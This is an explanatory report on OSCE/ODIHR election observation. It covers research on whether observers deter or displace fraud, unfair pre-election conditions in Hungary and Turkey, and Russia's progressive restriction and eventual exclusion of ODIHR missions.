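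ODIHR also has operational autonomy, so it runs missions without asking the OSCE's political bodies to approve each step. Its director appoints the head of mission, and governments do not clear the findings before publication. If they did, any state could veto criticism of itself. The autonomy does not extend to money, and a government can still block the budget for later missions.

The mix of nationalities makes it harder to portray a mission as the tool of one country. ODIHR limits the share of observers that any one state may provide, and observers may not work in their own country. ODIHR's *Long-Term Observers* (2026) lists two Russians among the long-term observers in Armenia. That mission later criticised Russia for putting pressure on Armenian voters. The example shows that ODIHR had not kept Russians out, but it does not prove that Moscow's nominees agreed with the criticism, because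 observers do not represent the states that send them.

Outside the OSCE, the main reference point is the Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation, which observer organisations launched at the United Nations in October 2005. The organisations agreed to base their work on international human rights law, follow the whole process rather than only election day, insist on minimum conditions and respect citizen observers. The declaration comes with a code of conduct for individual observers. By 2010, almost all international organisations that regularly observed elections had endorsed the declaration. It gives outsiders a way to tell serious observers from groups friendly to the government that visit briefly and praise the vote. However, it doesn't bind states, and an organisation can endorse it and still do poor work.

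Finally, ODIHR publishes a statement the day after the vote, while journalists and foreign ministries are still deciding what to make of the result. This leaves governments little time to lobby for softer wording, but it also means ODIHR reports before the election is over. In Armenia, ODIHR noted that its final assessment would depend partly on how the authorities dealt with the remaining results and complaints. Caucasian Knot's *PACE called the Russian interference in the elections in Armenia unprecedented* reported that the central commission later annulled the results at three polling stations, and that observers from the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly criticised the decision.

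The final report can take such events into account, but few people are paying attention by the time it is published. According to the handbook, it is due about two months after the election. The report on Albania's May 2025 election took five months, according to Albanian Times' *OSCE/ODIHR final report* (2025).

### When observers soften a verdict

Election monitors depend on being believed, yet they sometimes endorse very flawed elections. *D-Minus Elections* (Kelley 2009) set out this puzzle, and *Election Observers and Their Biases* (Kelley 2010) used case studies and a global dataset to look for patterns in monitors' assessments. The quality of the election mattered, but monitors also tended to be gentler when there had been violence before the vote, perhaps because they feared that condemnation would set off more. They were gentler too with countries that seemed to be moving towards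 democracy, with manipulation that took subtle legal or administrative forms, and with governments that the monitoring organizations' member states or donors wanted to protect.

Some of these motives are decent. An observer who expects riots, for example, has a reason to choose words carefully. But a government that learns this can benefit from a tense atmosphere, and Kelley warns that good intentions may damage monitors' credibility.

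These findings draw on data about missions between 1975 and 2004 by organisations that worked in very different ways, so they do not measure ODIHR's bias today. International IDEA's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, which uses data from the same project, found that the organisations' reports varied considerably in length, as did their work on the ground. ODIHR's long missions and published method leave less room for a lenient verdict than a short visit by a few dignitaries does.

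Drafters still have some discretion, because no formula turns several hundred findings into an opening sentence. The observers' statement on Armenia began with voters' "genuine choice among political alternatives in a well-run process" and turned later in the same paragraph to the criminal proceedings against opposition candidates. In closed sessions, the central commission had agreed to the prosecution of 12 candidates, all from two opposition parties. The drafters could have produced a much harsher headline from the same facts by reversing the order. They also criticised the government's pressure on voters and the bias of public television, so the order does not show that they were protecting a government that Western states favoured. But the opening lines, which most people quote, depend more on judgement than any other part of the statement.

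Parliamentarians also have a say in those lines. The delegation leaders try to agree on a joint text, but they have occasionally disagreed publicly.

A less visible weakness is that ODIHR depends on governments for observers. States pay for the observers they send, so taking part is easier for richer states and those with an interest in the country holding the election. Since 2001 ODIHR has had a voluntary fund to bring in observers from countries that seldom send any, mostly in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. Many foreign ministries were following the mission to Armenia closely, and it had no obvious shortage of observers. An election that attracts less interest could easily get fewer, and ODIHR cannot order any state to send more.

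### How many recommendations do governments carry out?

Each final report ends with recommendations. ODIHR rates how far governments have implemented them and publishes the ratings in a database. *Moldova parliamentary elections 2025* reports that, of the recommendations ODIHR made after Moldova's elections between 2021 and 2024, the country had fully implemented 9, mostly implemented 12 and partly implemented 21. Others were still outstanding, and ODIHR added 19 new ones. Even among the recommendations it had acted on, Moldova had fully or mostly implemented only half. Moldova wants to join the European Union and has strong reasons to cooperate, so many other countries probably do worse.

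ODIHR made 24 recommendations to Armenia after its 2021 election, 10 of them priorities. Parliament then changed the election law substantially and addressed several of them. But by February 2026 it still had not acted on advice about election disputes, the transparency of media ownership, the voting rights of people with mental disabilities and the rules that keep newly founded groups from observing elections. Some of these gaps directly affect whether the opposition can challenge a result or find out who controls the news.

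Implementation rates don't reflect such differences, because a new training manual counts as much as an independent court. ODIHR also judges for itself whether its advice was followed, and the rates don't show whether a government would have made a change anyway. An incumbent can improve its score by making polling stations easier to enter and voter lists easier to check, which does benefit voters, while keeping the friendly broadcaster and weak complaints system that help it win.

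## Does being watched make incumbents cheat less, or cheat differently?

Observers are not allowed to intervene when they see fraud, but their presence might still deter it. Researchers test this by comparing results at polling stations that observers visited with those at stations they did not. If the incumbent's supporters are stuffing ballot boxes and observers deter them, the incumbent should do worse at the visited stations. The comparison is fair only if both groups of stations would have had similar results without observers, and choosing the visited stations at random is the best way to make sure of that.

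### Election day in Armenia and Moscow

Hyde found that the assignment of observers to polling stations in Armenia's 2003 presidential election was close to random. She published the results in 2007 in *The Observer Effect in International Politics* and again in *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma*. President Robert Kocharian was seeking re-election, and his government was behind most of the cheating on election day. ODIHR's observers reported ballot-box stuffing, people voting more than once and officials trying to change the totals during the count.

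In the first round, on 19 February, observers visited 748 of about 1,760 polling stations. Kocharian averaged 54.2 per cent at the stations they did not visit and 5.9 points less at those they did. In the run-off on 5 March, they visited 623 stations, where his share was 2 points lower than elsewhere. His March share was also 4 points lower at stations that observers had visited in February. Hyde suggests that officials there expected the observers to come back. Observers visited many stations in both rounds, so perhaps half of the gap in the run-off came from the first-round visits.

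These effects may have changed the course of the election. Kocharian officially won 49.48 per cent in the first round, half a point short of the majority he needed to avoid a run-off. A loss of 5.9 points at 42 per cent of stations would have lowered his national share by about 2.5 points. He then won the run-off comfortably.

The choice of stations counts as random only if the people who made it knew nothing that predicts voting or fraud at a station, the teams kept to their lists, and officials could not guess where the teams would go. ODIHR teams often choose their own stations, but in 2003 the mission gave each team a list. Hyde reports that staff picked the stations arbitrarily from the full register, aiming only to cover the whole country and avoid overlaps, and that they had no data on how people at each station usually voted. Hyde also found no significant difference in first-round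 voting between the stations visited in the run-off and the others, but the estimates are imprecise, so the check could have missed a modest difference.

Two facts fit less well with a random choice of stations. Observers visited 70 per cent of stations in the capital, Yerevan, but only 26 per cent in the northern region of Shirak. They were also about twice as likely to visit a station in March if they had visited it in February, which suggests that something lasting, perhaps ease of access, affected where they went. If voters in the capital liked Kocharian less, he would have done worse at the visited stations even in an honest election. Hyde's estimate is almost the same, at 5.5 points, after allowing for urban stations and for those near Nagorno-Karabakh, Kocharian's home region. Comparing stations only within the same region would be a stricter test. The choice was probably close enough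 to random to show that observers had an effect, but the size of that effect is less certain.

A change in vote share need not mean less fraud, either. In Indonesia's 2004 presidential run-off, Hyde helped the Carter Center, an American organisation that observes elections, assign its teams to villages at random. Few people expected cheating, and the incumbent, Megawati Sukarnoputri, did slightly better where observers had gone. Hyde attributes this to polling officials following the rules more carefully. The Armenian result is easier to interpret because there is much other evidence of fraud in the incumbent's favour.

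For Russia's parliamentary election of December 2011, Ruben Enikolopov and four colleagues chose which Moscow polling stations would be observed. They worked with a volunteer group called Citizen Observer, which sent people to 156 of the city's 3,164 ordinary stations. According to Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow* (2013), the researchers kept their selection secret from officials and observers until the last possible moment. Slides by one of the researchers, *2011 Russian legislative elections* (2012), show that they took the first station in each district and then every 25th. This is not strictly random, but a station's place on its district's list probably had no effect on how its voters felt about the ruling party.

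United Russia, the ruling party, did much worse at these stations. The researchers concluded that its true share in Moscow was at least 11 percentage points below the official count, according to the abstract reprinted by Election Updates, a Caltech blog. They say "at least" because some fraud may have happened in front of the observers.

The same election produced a very different result elsewhere. In *Election observer effects*, Buzin, Brondum and Robertson (2016) randomly assigned 768 observers to polling stations in 21 Russian cities and found only small effects on turnout and on the ruling party's vote. Perhaps those cities had less ballot stuffing than Moscow. It may also be that officials changed the totals after the totals left the polling station, or that employers had pressured their staff beforehand. An observer sitting by the ballot box would have prevented neither. Observers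 can evidently have a large effect on election-day fraud, but not everywhere.

### Cheating somewhere else

A gap between visited and unvisited stations can also arise if cheating moves from the former to the latter. If all the false votes that observers prevented at the stations they visited in Armenia had instead been cast at the other stations, spread evenly, Kocharian's share would have fallen by 3.4 points where observers went and risen by 2.5 points elsewhere. The gap would still have been 5.9 points, but his national total would not have changed, and the observers would not have forced a run-off.

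This matters much less for the Moscow result, because observers covered only 5 per cent of the stations. Even if all the fraud they prevented had moved to the other 95 per cent, it would have added only about half a percentage point there. A simple comparison of observed and unobserved stations is less informative about a mission's total effect when the mission covers more stations.

Ichino and Schündeln, in *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?* (2012), designed an experiment to detect this kind of displacement during Ghana's 2008 voter registration. The electoral commission had expected about 800,000 new voters but registered nearly 2 million, which brought the total above the country's estimated adult population. Some of these people had lost their voter cards and registered again by mistake. But party agents were also busing supporters to registration centres, and officials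 could not check anyone's identity.

The researchers worked with a coalition of Ghanaian citizen observers. They picked 13 constituencies at random for observation and 26 for comparison. Within the 13, they sent observers to about a quarter of the electoral areas, the smaller units in which people register. They then mapped all 868 areas in the experiment to see what happened both in the areas observers visited and in those nearby.

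Registration had grown by about 26 per cent on average since 2004. In the observed constituencies, it grew 3.5 percentage points less in areas with an observer than in areas without one. But registration in an area grew 2.7 points more for each observed area within five kilometres. Party agents who met an observer at one centre most likely drove their supporters to the next. When the researchers left the neighbouring areas out of the analysis, they found no significant effect, because the displaced registrations hid it.

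Displacement offset only part of the benefit. Registration growth was also about 4 points lower across the observed constituencies as a whole, although the evidence for this is weaker. Ichino and Schündeln estimate that observers prevented about 4,600 registrations in the 13 constituencies. Scaled up to the whole country, that would be 87,000, in a year when fewer than 50,000 votes decided the presidency. They caution that their constituencies were not a representative sample.

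In Ghana's 2012 election, whether observers displaced fraud or violence depended on local politics. Joseph Asunka and colleagues sent citizen observers to polling stations on election day, and in *Electoral fraud or violence* (2019) they report that both fraud and violence fell at those stations. Where one party dominated, its activists moved the fraud to stations without an observer. In competitive areas, party activists moved the violence instead, which takes less local organisation than moving fraud.

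EGAP's *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*, a summary by a network of political scientists, concludes that observers reduced fraud overall. Even in districts with many observers, the displacement of fraud to unobserved stations raised overvoting (more votes than registered voters) by only 13 per cent. In competitive districts, fraud fell even at stations without observers. But in the two main parties' strongholds, displacement was very large. Observers therefore seem to achieve the least where one party already controls local life, and a mission that spreads its teams evenly would put too few there.

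This evidence from Ghana all concerns citizen observers, who are far more numerous than foreign ones. A foreign mission might displace more fraud, because its teams are easy to recognise, or less, because they move around unpredictably all day.

### Cheating earlier, or by other means

An incumbent can also move fraud to another time. Russia now often holds elections over several days, so ballots spend at least one night in the polling station. *A dual approach to proving electoral fraud using statistics and forensic evidence* examines a three-day council election in the town of Vlasikha in September 2024. It concludes that the presence of observers "no longer impeded the fraud", which had moved to the nights. Observers could still help detect it by recording the order in which officials counted the ballots. The researchers then calculated how likely such long runs of identical votes would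 be if nobody had added or swapped ballots in stacks. One town cannot show how common this is, but the case suggests that the effect measured in Moscow in 2011 may no longer hold in Russia.

Some methods of cheating do not involve election day. *In the Shadow of Democracy Promotion* (Beaulieu and Hyde 2009) uses the term "strategic manipulation" for cheating that an incumbent designs so that observers will not catch or condemn it. Beaulieu and Hyde argue that opposition parties who expect this have a reason to boycott, because if they take part they are likely to lose and observers may then call the election acceptable. They find that boycotts are more common when international observers are present. By boycotting, parties can signal to the outside world that something is wrong even if polling day is calm. In Haiti in November 2000, for example, all the main opposition parties stayed away,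 Jean-Bertrand Aristide won 92 per cent of the vote, and donors suspended aid or sent it through private organisations.

But parties also boycott elections because they expect to lose a fair vote, and observers tend to go where the parties are already in conflict. So the link between observers and boycotts is weaker evidence of strategic manipulation than the experiments are of deterrence.

Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno (2012) studied 944 elections between 1990 and 2007 to see what happened to countries after observers left. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Obsolete Observers?*, they found that high-quality monitoring was "robustly associated" with later declines in the rule of law, administrative performance and media freedom. They argue that incumbents who can no longer safely stuff ballot boxes put pressure on courts, civil servants and journalists instead. If they are right, observers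 may have pushed some governments towards a more harmful way of cheating, because a government that has taken over the courts to win an election still controls them afterwards, whereas ballot stuffing falsifies a single election.

Other governments' reactions seem to encourage this. Despite a crackdown before Ukraine's 2004 presidential election, the United States and the European Union did not condemn the election until evidence of false vote counts appeared. In Armenia in 2007, pro-government parties won easily and observers judged the parliamentary election acceptable, although the country was no better governed.

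### Did the observers cause the decline?

Governments decide whether to invite observers and organisations decide where to send them, so the 944 elections behind Simpser and Donno's alarming finding were not a randomised experiment. Suppose that governments already planning to weaken the courts run 50 per cent of observed elections and 20 per cent of unobserved ones (invented figures), and that all carry out their plans. The courts would then decline more often after observed elections, even if the observers had made no difference. Selection can also have the opposite effect, since governments that are becoming more democratic have good reason to invite observers.

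One solution is to compare each country with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as wealth or a history of dictatorship. This does not help if a government changes its plans and invites observers at about the same time. Another solution is matching, which pairs observed elections with unobserved ones in similar countries. *Election Monitoring*, by Daxecker and Schneider, uses matching to study elections with several monitoring organisations, because governments that invite strict monitors may differ from those that prefer lenient ones. Matching accounts only for characteristics that researchers can measure, and they can't measure a president's private intention to take over the courts.

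The decline followed high-quality monitoring, which is some further evidence that incumbents were trying to avoid criticism, since lenient monitors offer little criticism to avoid. But strict organisations also choose which countries to monitor, and may prefer those that already worry them.

Another difficulty is that some of the data depend on the observers' own reports. In *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma*, Hyde finds that a country's score on the Polity index, which rates political systems from −10 to 10, rises by 1.7 points when it invites observers, while a negative report lowers it by almost one point. Hyde also notes that the people who compile Polity and similar indices read the observers' reports. Part of the change in score may therefore reflect what observers wrote rather than a change in the country. Ichino and Schündeln point out that studies which measure fraud from such reports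 will also underestimate it if it has moved to where observers can't see it.

The evidence that observers reduce fraud at many of the stations they visit is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they damage institutions. However, ODIHR's own reports contain plenty of evidence that incumbents who want to win unfairly have methods that observers do not prevent. This is a weaker version of the second claim, but it is enough to matter here.

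### How ODIHR reports on an unfair contest

Hungary is a good example because its voting was so orderly. At the parliamentary election of 12 April 2026, observers rated the voting positively at 99 per cent of the polling stations they visited, but ODIHR and its partners still concluded that "there was no level playing field". The table lists methods an incumbent can use before election day and what the observers found about each.

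| Method | Why it is hard to observe | Findings in Hungary, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping rivals off the ballot | Each rejection may have a lawful reason | Officials handled registration professionally, but a party needed candidates in 71 of 106 constituencies to run a national list |
| Media capture | Friendly owners and editors need no written orders | Clear bias towards the ruling party on public television and radio and some private channels |
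| Use of state resources | Party messages can pass as public information | Government campaigns and state-owned companies repeated the ruling party's messages |
| Pressure on people who depend on the state for work or benefits | Threats are private, and victims may fear losing their income | Credible reports of pressure on Roma and other vulnerable voters through public work schemes and social services |
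| Changes to election law | They look technical and may pass years before the vote | New boundaries for over a third of constituencies, and no more limits on campaign spending |
| Opaque online campaigning | It is hard to trace who makes and pays for material | AI-generated videos that discredited opponents, and confusion over which authority was responsible |

Some of these changes happened long before ODIHR's mission opened on 26 February 2026. Parliament redrew the constituencies in 2024, moving two seats from Budapest to the surrounding county. ODIHR could examine the map and the law, but could not observe how they were drafted. Populations had shifted, so some change was necessary, but no independent body oversaw it, and many people told the observers that the new map favoured the ruling party, Fidesz. Under the new map, 20 constituencies still differed from the average number of voters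 by more than 10 per cent.

Another change, in 2022, affected the National Election Commission, which rules on complaints. Parliament took away the votes of commission members from parties that had no group in parliament. The main challenger in 2026, Tisza, was a new party, so its representative could attend meetings but not vote. The members appointed by Fidesz and its ally regularly voted with those elected by parliament. The commission refused to consider half of the pre-election complaints on technical grounds, often with reasoning that ODIHR found questionable. All this was public and the commission met its deadlines, so an observer checking only for transparency and punctuality would have rated it well.

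ODIHR has no equivalent of the 99 per cent figure for fairness, so it describes such findings and then makes an overall judgement. It measures some aspects of fairness, such as how television covered each party, but does not estimate how many votes the bias was worth. Its reports are therefore less precise about what went wrong in an election than about what went well.

Observation also did not stop the Hungarian government from tilting the contest further between elections. ODIHR had sent a similar mission in April 2022, as The Brussels Times' *Elections in Hungary fall again short of international standards, say election observers* notes, and had criticised the uneven conditions then too. The government held a referendum on child protection on the same day as the 2022 election. Worthy News' *OSCE Criticizes Hungary's Elections, Referendum* quotes the observers as saying that the referendum's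 rules were largely "inadequate for a democratic process" and that voters did not receive balanced information. Over the next four years parliament amended the election law extensively. It abolished the spending limits and did not adopt ODIHR's advice on state resources, public media and citizen observers.

Hungary's methods were mostly legal under its own law. Turkey's constitutional referendum of April 2017 combined an unfair campaign with late changes to the counting rules. The proposal to greatly increase the president's powers passed with 51.4 per cent, a margin of 1.38 million votes. *Forensic analysis of Turkish elections in 2017–2018* quotes ODIHR's finding that the campaign took place on an "unlevel playing field". The electoral authorities also changed the criteria for a valid ballot, which according to ODIHR undermined "an important safeguard" and contradicted the law. Officials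 reportedly accepted ballots without the official stamp. Observers can usually recognise a stuffed ballot box, but after this change a polling station could follow its latest instructions and still count ballots that the law excluded.

ODIHR could describe this problem but not work out how many votes it affected. Statistical methods can help, because unusual patterns of turnout and results may indicate ballot stuffing or pressure on voters. Klimek, Aykaç and Thurner (2023) applied such tests in *Forensic analysis of the Turkey 2023 presidential election* and found extreme swings in remote areas, which observers find hard to reach. But such swings can also have innocent causes, and these tests cannot detect the influence of a biased television channel on opinion across the whole country.

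### An incumbent can still lose

Fidesz lost the 2026 election heavily. It and its ally had won 135 of the 199 seats in 2022. In 2026 it fell to 52, while Tisza took 141, according to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a review of the new government's first hundred days. Turnout was almost 80 per cent, a record.

This does not mean that the observers were wrong about the playing field. Suppose an incumbent's advantages add five percentage points to its vote in a two-party contest. An incumbent that would get 46 per cent in a fair election would win with 51, but one that would get 40 per cent would still lose with 45. The contest is equally unfair in both cases, but the advantages change the winner only in the first. ODIHR evidently took this view, because its final report, published on 30 November 2026, repeated the criticism seven months after Fidesz had lost power. The report's recommendations,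 which now fall to Tisza's government, include an independent body for constituency boundaries and an explicit ban on using state resources in campaigns.

The clean voting probably mattered for the result, because Tisza's victory would have been much less secure if officials had been willing to invent a few hundred thousand votes. An incumbent who can falsify the count is much harder to remove than one who relies only on friendly media and favourable rules, and who can still lose if enough voters turn away. Hungary is therefore evidence against dismissing election-day observation as a distraction, even though nobody knows whether the observers affected how honestly officials counted.

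An electoral system that exaggerates the winner's majority gave Tisza, the new governing party, more than two thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution. Tisza now has less to gain from some of the reforms ODIHR recommends than it did in opposition.

### When the incumbent knows what the monitor measures

Any monitor that publishes its method, as ODIHR does in order to be believed, also shows incumbents what to avoid. How they respond depends largely on how expensive and risky the alternatives are. Suppose ballot stuffing takes 1 unit of money and risk for each point of vote share, and buying up newspapers takes 3. Without observers, the incumbent stuffs ballot boxes. Observers raise the figure for stuffing to 5. If a point of vote share is worth 4 units to the incumbent, he switches to buying newspapers. If it is worth only 2, he stops cheating. The monitor would see ballot stuffing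 disappear in both cases, and could not tell from its own observations whether it had deterred the cheating or led the incumbent to cheat another way.

To learn whether incumbents cheat less or just differently, a monitor has to look where it normally doesn't. Ichino and Schündeln could measure whether cheating moved elsewhere only because the Ghanaian coalition agreed to leave many areas without observers. The coalition kept a few constituencies out of the experiment because it did not want to risk leaving them unwatched. Other monitors would face the same choice between protecting the places that worry them most and learning whether their work has any effect.

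Secrecy and random selection help when there are many similar things to inspect, such as polling stations. Officials who do not know which 5 per cent of stations a monitor will visit have to behave as if theirs might be among them. But a country has only one election law and one public broadcaster, and everybody knows the monitor will examine them. For these, it helps to track changes continuously between elections, because a mission that arrives eight weeks before the vote will find most decisions already made. It also helps to compare those changes with evidence from outside the monitor's own reports.

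Covering more methods of cheating also makes a monitor's findings easier to dispute. A government can hardly dispute a film of an official stuffing a ballot box, but it can argue for years about whether a broadcaster is biased or a constituency map is unfair. A monitor that reports only what it can count will have fewer judgements to defend, but it will miss much of the cheating.

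## How did Russia move from limiting observers to not inviting them, and who followed?

OSCE observers first watched a Russian election in 1993, and ODIHR's early reports praised the country's progress. Marchesano's *Election Observation as a Point of Contention* links the end of this goodwill to the "colour revolutions" of 2003 to 2005, when disputed elections led to changes of government in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan. Moscow held the observers' critical reports partly responsible. Marchesano thinks this is misleading, because the reports set out facts and could not have caused the protests by themselves. Russia also had a grievance of its own because, as Evers notes, the observers' report on its 2003 parliamentary election questioned whether the country was willing to meet European standards at all.

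The table shows what happened at the national elections that followed.

| Election | What Russia offered | What ODIHR did |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, December 2007 | 70 observers, a month before the vote | Tried to go, then cancelled when visas did not arrive |
| President, March 2008 | A small mission, for the last days of the campaign | Cancelled |
| Parliament, December 2011 | 200 observers | Observed, after asking for 260 |
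| President 2012, parliament 2016, president 2018 | Access | Observed |
| Parliament, September 2021 | 50 observers | Declined, having judged that it needed 500 |
| President, March 2024 | No invitation | Could not observe |
| Parliament, September 2026 | No invitation | Could not observe |

### Late invitations and missing visas

Before the 2007 election, Russian officials kept assuring ODIHR that an invitation was coming, but it took two months, a spokeswoman said in RFE/RL's *Blaming Moscow, OSCE Says It Won't Monitor Russian Vote* (2007). The invitation arrived on 31 October, for a vote on 2 December. Candidate registration had ended three days before it arrived, according to RFE/RL's *Russia* (2007). In 2003 the OSCE had sent some 450 observers, about 50 of whom arrived early enough to follow registration. In 2007 Russia would accept 70. Trend's *Russia dismisses concerns over election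 monitors* (2007) reported that Vladimir Churov, who chaired Russia's Central Election Commission, asked where any document said that an election's legitimacy "depends on the number of international observers".

ODIHR cancelled because of visas, not because of the cap. It asked to send 20 experts on 7 November and 50 more observers on 15 November, and gave up on 16 November because Russia had not issued the visas, according to ODIHR (2007). Churov said the visas were waiting at ODIHR's headquarters in Warsaw, but ODIHR's spokeswoman told CBS News that they had certainly not been ready by late the previous evening. Even if Churov was right, the observers would have had only about two weeks in the country.

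For the presidential election of 2 March 2008, Russia refused the usual planning visit and sent its invitation on 28 January. RFE/RL reported that observers could not enter until 20 February, eleven days before the vote. ODIHR replied with the minimum conditions it needed for a limited mission. According to ODIHR (2008), the election commission said it could not meet them, Russia denied visas to the advance team, and ODIHR cancelled the mission on 7 February. DW reported that Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov called the conditions an ultimatum and said that "self-respecting countries do not accept ultimatums."

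Russia also had a legal argument. Its foreign ministry said in November 2007 that the Copenhagen Document obliged it only to invite foreign observers, and that it was "obviously absurd" to hold states to rules nobody had signed. This is a fair reading of paragraph 8, which sets no deadline and no minimum number. But Russia had also agreed in Budapest in 1994 that ODIHR would work before, during and after elections, and an observer who arrives eleven days before the vote cannot do the pre-election work. Strohal, then ODIHR's director, made this point when he cancelled the 2008 mission, whose experts had already missed candidate registration and part of the campaign.

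### The proposals of 2007

Six weeks before the late invitation, Russia and six other former Soviet republics had tried to change the rules for everyone. Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan joined it in proposing "Basic Principles" for ODIHR's election work. According to RFE/RL and Marchesano, the principles and related Russian proposals would have meant that:

- ODIHR sent no more than 50 observers to any election, and the same number to every country.
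- The host government agreed to the mission's staff and to the publication of its report.
- Observers said nothing in public until the host had announced official results and the Permanent Council had received the report.
- ODIHR made technical recommendations only if the host asked for them.

Russia also wanted to put ODIHR under the direct supervision of the Permanent Council. Because the council decides by consensus, any government could then have blocked a report on its own election. Missions of equal size would be unfair, because 50 observers would be plenty for Iceland but hardly noticeable in Russia.

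The proposals themselves needed consensus and did not come close to it. The United States announced that it would oppose them, most other states rejected them, and the European Union had a competing draft. At the OSCE's ministerial meeting in Madrid that November, Lavrov dismissed ODIHR's "unfounded claims" to autonomy and said that the dispute seemed to have reached the "point of no return", according to the OSCE's text of his speech (2007). The meeting ended without a final declaration.

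RFE/RL suggested at the time that Russia might be using the proposals as a bargaining chip to win support for Kazakhstan's bid to chair the OSCE. That may explain the timing, but Russia was serious about the content. Churov hinted on 19 November that ODIHR might not be invited to the presidential election unless it adopted the proposals, according to a summary of reporting by Belton and Wagstyl (2007). Russia could limit ODIHR's missions on its own territory without the consent of the other states, which it needed for limits across the region. In 2021 it capped ODIHR's mission at 50 people, the limit in the proposals.

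### Four elections with observers

Relations improved under Strohal's successor, Janez Lenarčič, who went to Moscow several times. In August 2011 ODIHR sent a team to assess what kind of mission Russia's next parliamentary election needed. It called the trip a "Pre-Election Assessment Visit" because the usual name sounded too prescriptive. ODIHR then asked for 260 observers. According to The Moscow Times' *Churov Says OSCE Elections Team Too Big*, Churov said this was twice as many as needed. Lenarčič told The Moscow Times (2011) that he had not come "to negotiate figures", but Russia invited 200 and ODIHR accepted.

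The observers remained critical even when Russia gave them access. In 2011 they found that the contest was slanted towards the ruling party and that there were serious problems during the count. They described the 2012 presidential election as skewed in Vladimir Putin's favour. In 2016 they praised the election commission for working more openly, but criticised restrictions on political freedoms and tight control of the media. In 2018 they found that the presidential election lacked real competition. Large protests followed the 2011 vote, yet Marchesano reports that nobody in the Russian government treated ODIHR's statement as a provocation.

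ODIHR had made other concessions. It recruited more observers from former Soviet states, used more Russian in its missions and cut back on recommendations about "political will". Marchesano concludes that none of this reduced Russia's hostility, because Russia objected to ODIHR's independence, which ODIHR would not give up. The concessions may still have been worth making, since ODIHR then observed four national elections in a row.

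In the same essay, written for a yearbook published in 2015, Marchesano thought Russia was unlikely to refuse all compromise, because it feared isolation and wanted other powers to treat it as an equal, and the OSCE helped with both. He added that the conflict in Ukraine could upset this arrangement. His forecast held for the next two elections, but the arrangement later broke down, as he had warned it might.

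### Fifty observers instead of five hundred

ODIHR's needs assessment team recommended sending 80 long-term and 420 short-term observers to the parliamentary election of September 2021. Russia, citing the pandemic, allowed ODIHR 50 observers and the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly 10, and both institutions declined to send any. ODIHR's *No OSCE observers for Russian parliamentary elections following major limitations* (2021) states that no Russian rule on entry or travel prevented a full mission, and that officials had not explained why other precautions would be insufficient.

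Ella Pamfilova, who by then chaired the election commission, said she deeply regretted ODIHR's decision not to send observers. She pointed out that ODIHR had sent smaller teams to the United States, Poland, Ukraine and several other countries during the pandemic, according to TASS's *CEC chair regrets ODIHR’s decision not to send observers to Duma election*. She also offered ODIHR's unused places to other foreign observers. A general limit on foreign visitors would be consistent with that offer, but it would not explain why ODIHR was given a tenth of the places it had asked for. ODIHR's director, Matteo Mecacci, had said when he announced the decision that observers must be able to decide for themselves how many people they need.

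Any such cap forces a monitor either to stay away or to risk lending its name to an election it cannot judge. The 420 short-term observers would have formed 210 pairs, each able to watch one count. Fifty observers make only 25 pairs, even if all of them watch polling stations and none follow the campaign. If officials falsify the count at 20 per cent of stations and the observers choose their stations at random, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points with 210 counts and about 16 points with 25. A typical result from the smaller mission would be compatible with fraud at anywhere from 4 to 36 per cent of stations. The government could still announce that the OSCE had observed the election, even though the mission could not tell scattered cheating from fraud on a national scale.

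If the monitor declines to send observers, the government can say that they refused to come. Human Rights House Foundation's *OSCE refuses to send the observers on State Duma elections* reports that Putin said in 2007 that ODIHR had withdrawn on the US State Department's advice to make the election look illegitimate, and that the OSCE denied this. TASS's *Duma commission views ODIHR’s decision as launch of program discrediting election* reports that in 2021 Vasily Piskarev, head of a parliamentary commission on foreign interference, said that ODIHR stays away when it knows it will find no serious violations. ODIHR had no findings with which to rebut this claim.

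ODIHR could reasonably have accepted the 50 places, used them for one of its smaller formats and stated plainly what it could not judge. But if hosts could choose the format, the governments most likely to be condemned would pick one that never leads to condemnation, and they could cite Russia as the precedent.

ODIHR has not always applied the same minimum. In 2007 it was prepared to observe with 70 people, and in 2011 it accepted about three quarters of the observers it wanted. Its refusal in 2021 was therefore a judgement that 50 people could not do the job, and others could reasonably have judged differently. Stating a minimum in advance makes it clearer who is responsible when a mission fails, but when ODIHR did so in 2008, Lavrov objected to the minimum itself.

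### No invitation at all

Russia did not invite the OSCE to observe its presidential election in March 2024. Before the parliamentary election of 18 to 20 September 2026, ODIHR asked to send a needs assessment mission and got no substantive response, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly. On 6 August, ODIHR and the Assembly announced that they had received no invitation. The parliamentary election was the third national election in a row without their observers.

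Russian officials no longer gave a practical reason such as the pandemic. Maria Zakharova, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, said that ODIHR was notorious for double standards and that "for exactly these reasons" it would not take part (Interfax, *БДИПЧ ОБСЕ не будет принимать участие в наблюдении за выборами в Госдуму*, 2026). She did not say that the decision was Russia's. Russia did invite 12 other international organisations and more than 100 countries, 55 of which had accepted by 20 August (Ananyeva, *МИД*, 2026).

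On the first day of voting, Pamfilova said that ODIHR prepares its negative reports before its experts reach the polling stations and ignores those who find that all is well, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Памфилова* (2026). A Russian official made a similar accusation in 2007, telling American diplomats that a "small, closed group of biased people" wrote the reports, according to WikiLeaks' *Cable 07MOSCOW5527* (2007). A core team writes the statement, with some discretion over emphasis. But Russia's election commission regularly lent observers to ODIHR missions, and they could have said so if a mission had replaced their findings with a prepared text.

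Russian Election Monitor's *Statement on the Russian election 2026* (2026) describes some of what ODIHR would have had to examine. Parties nominated 27 per cent fewer lists than in 2021, and a quarter fewer candidates ran in single-member constituencies. The authorities registered Yabloko, a small liberal party, which became the only party on the national ballot to openly oppose the war in Ukraine. Public interest in it rose sharply, and on 10 August the Supreme Court removed its list from the ballot. A week later a court sentenced its deputy chair, Lev Shlosberg, to 11 years in prison. If ODIHR had followed the timetable it used in Armenia, its experts would have reached Moscow about a week before the Supreme Court ruled.

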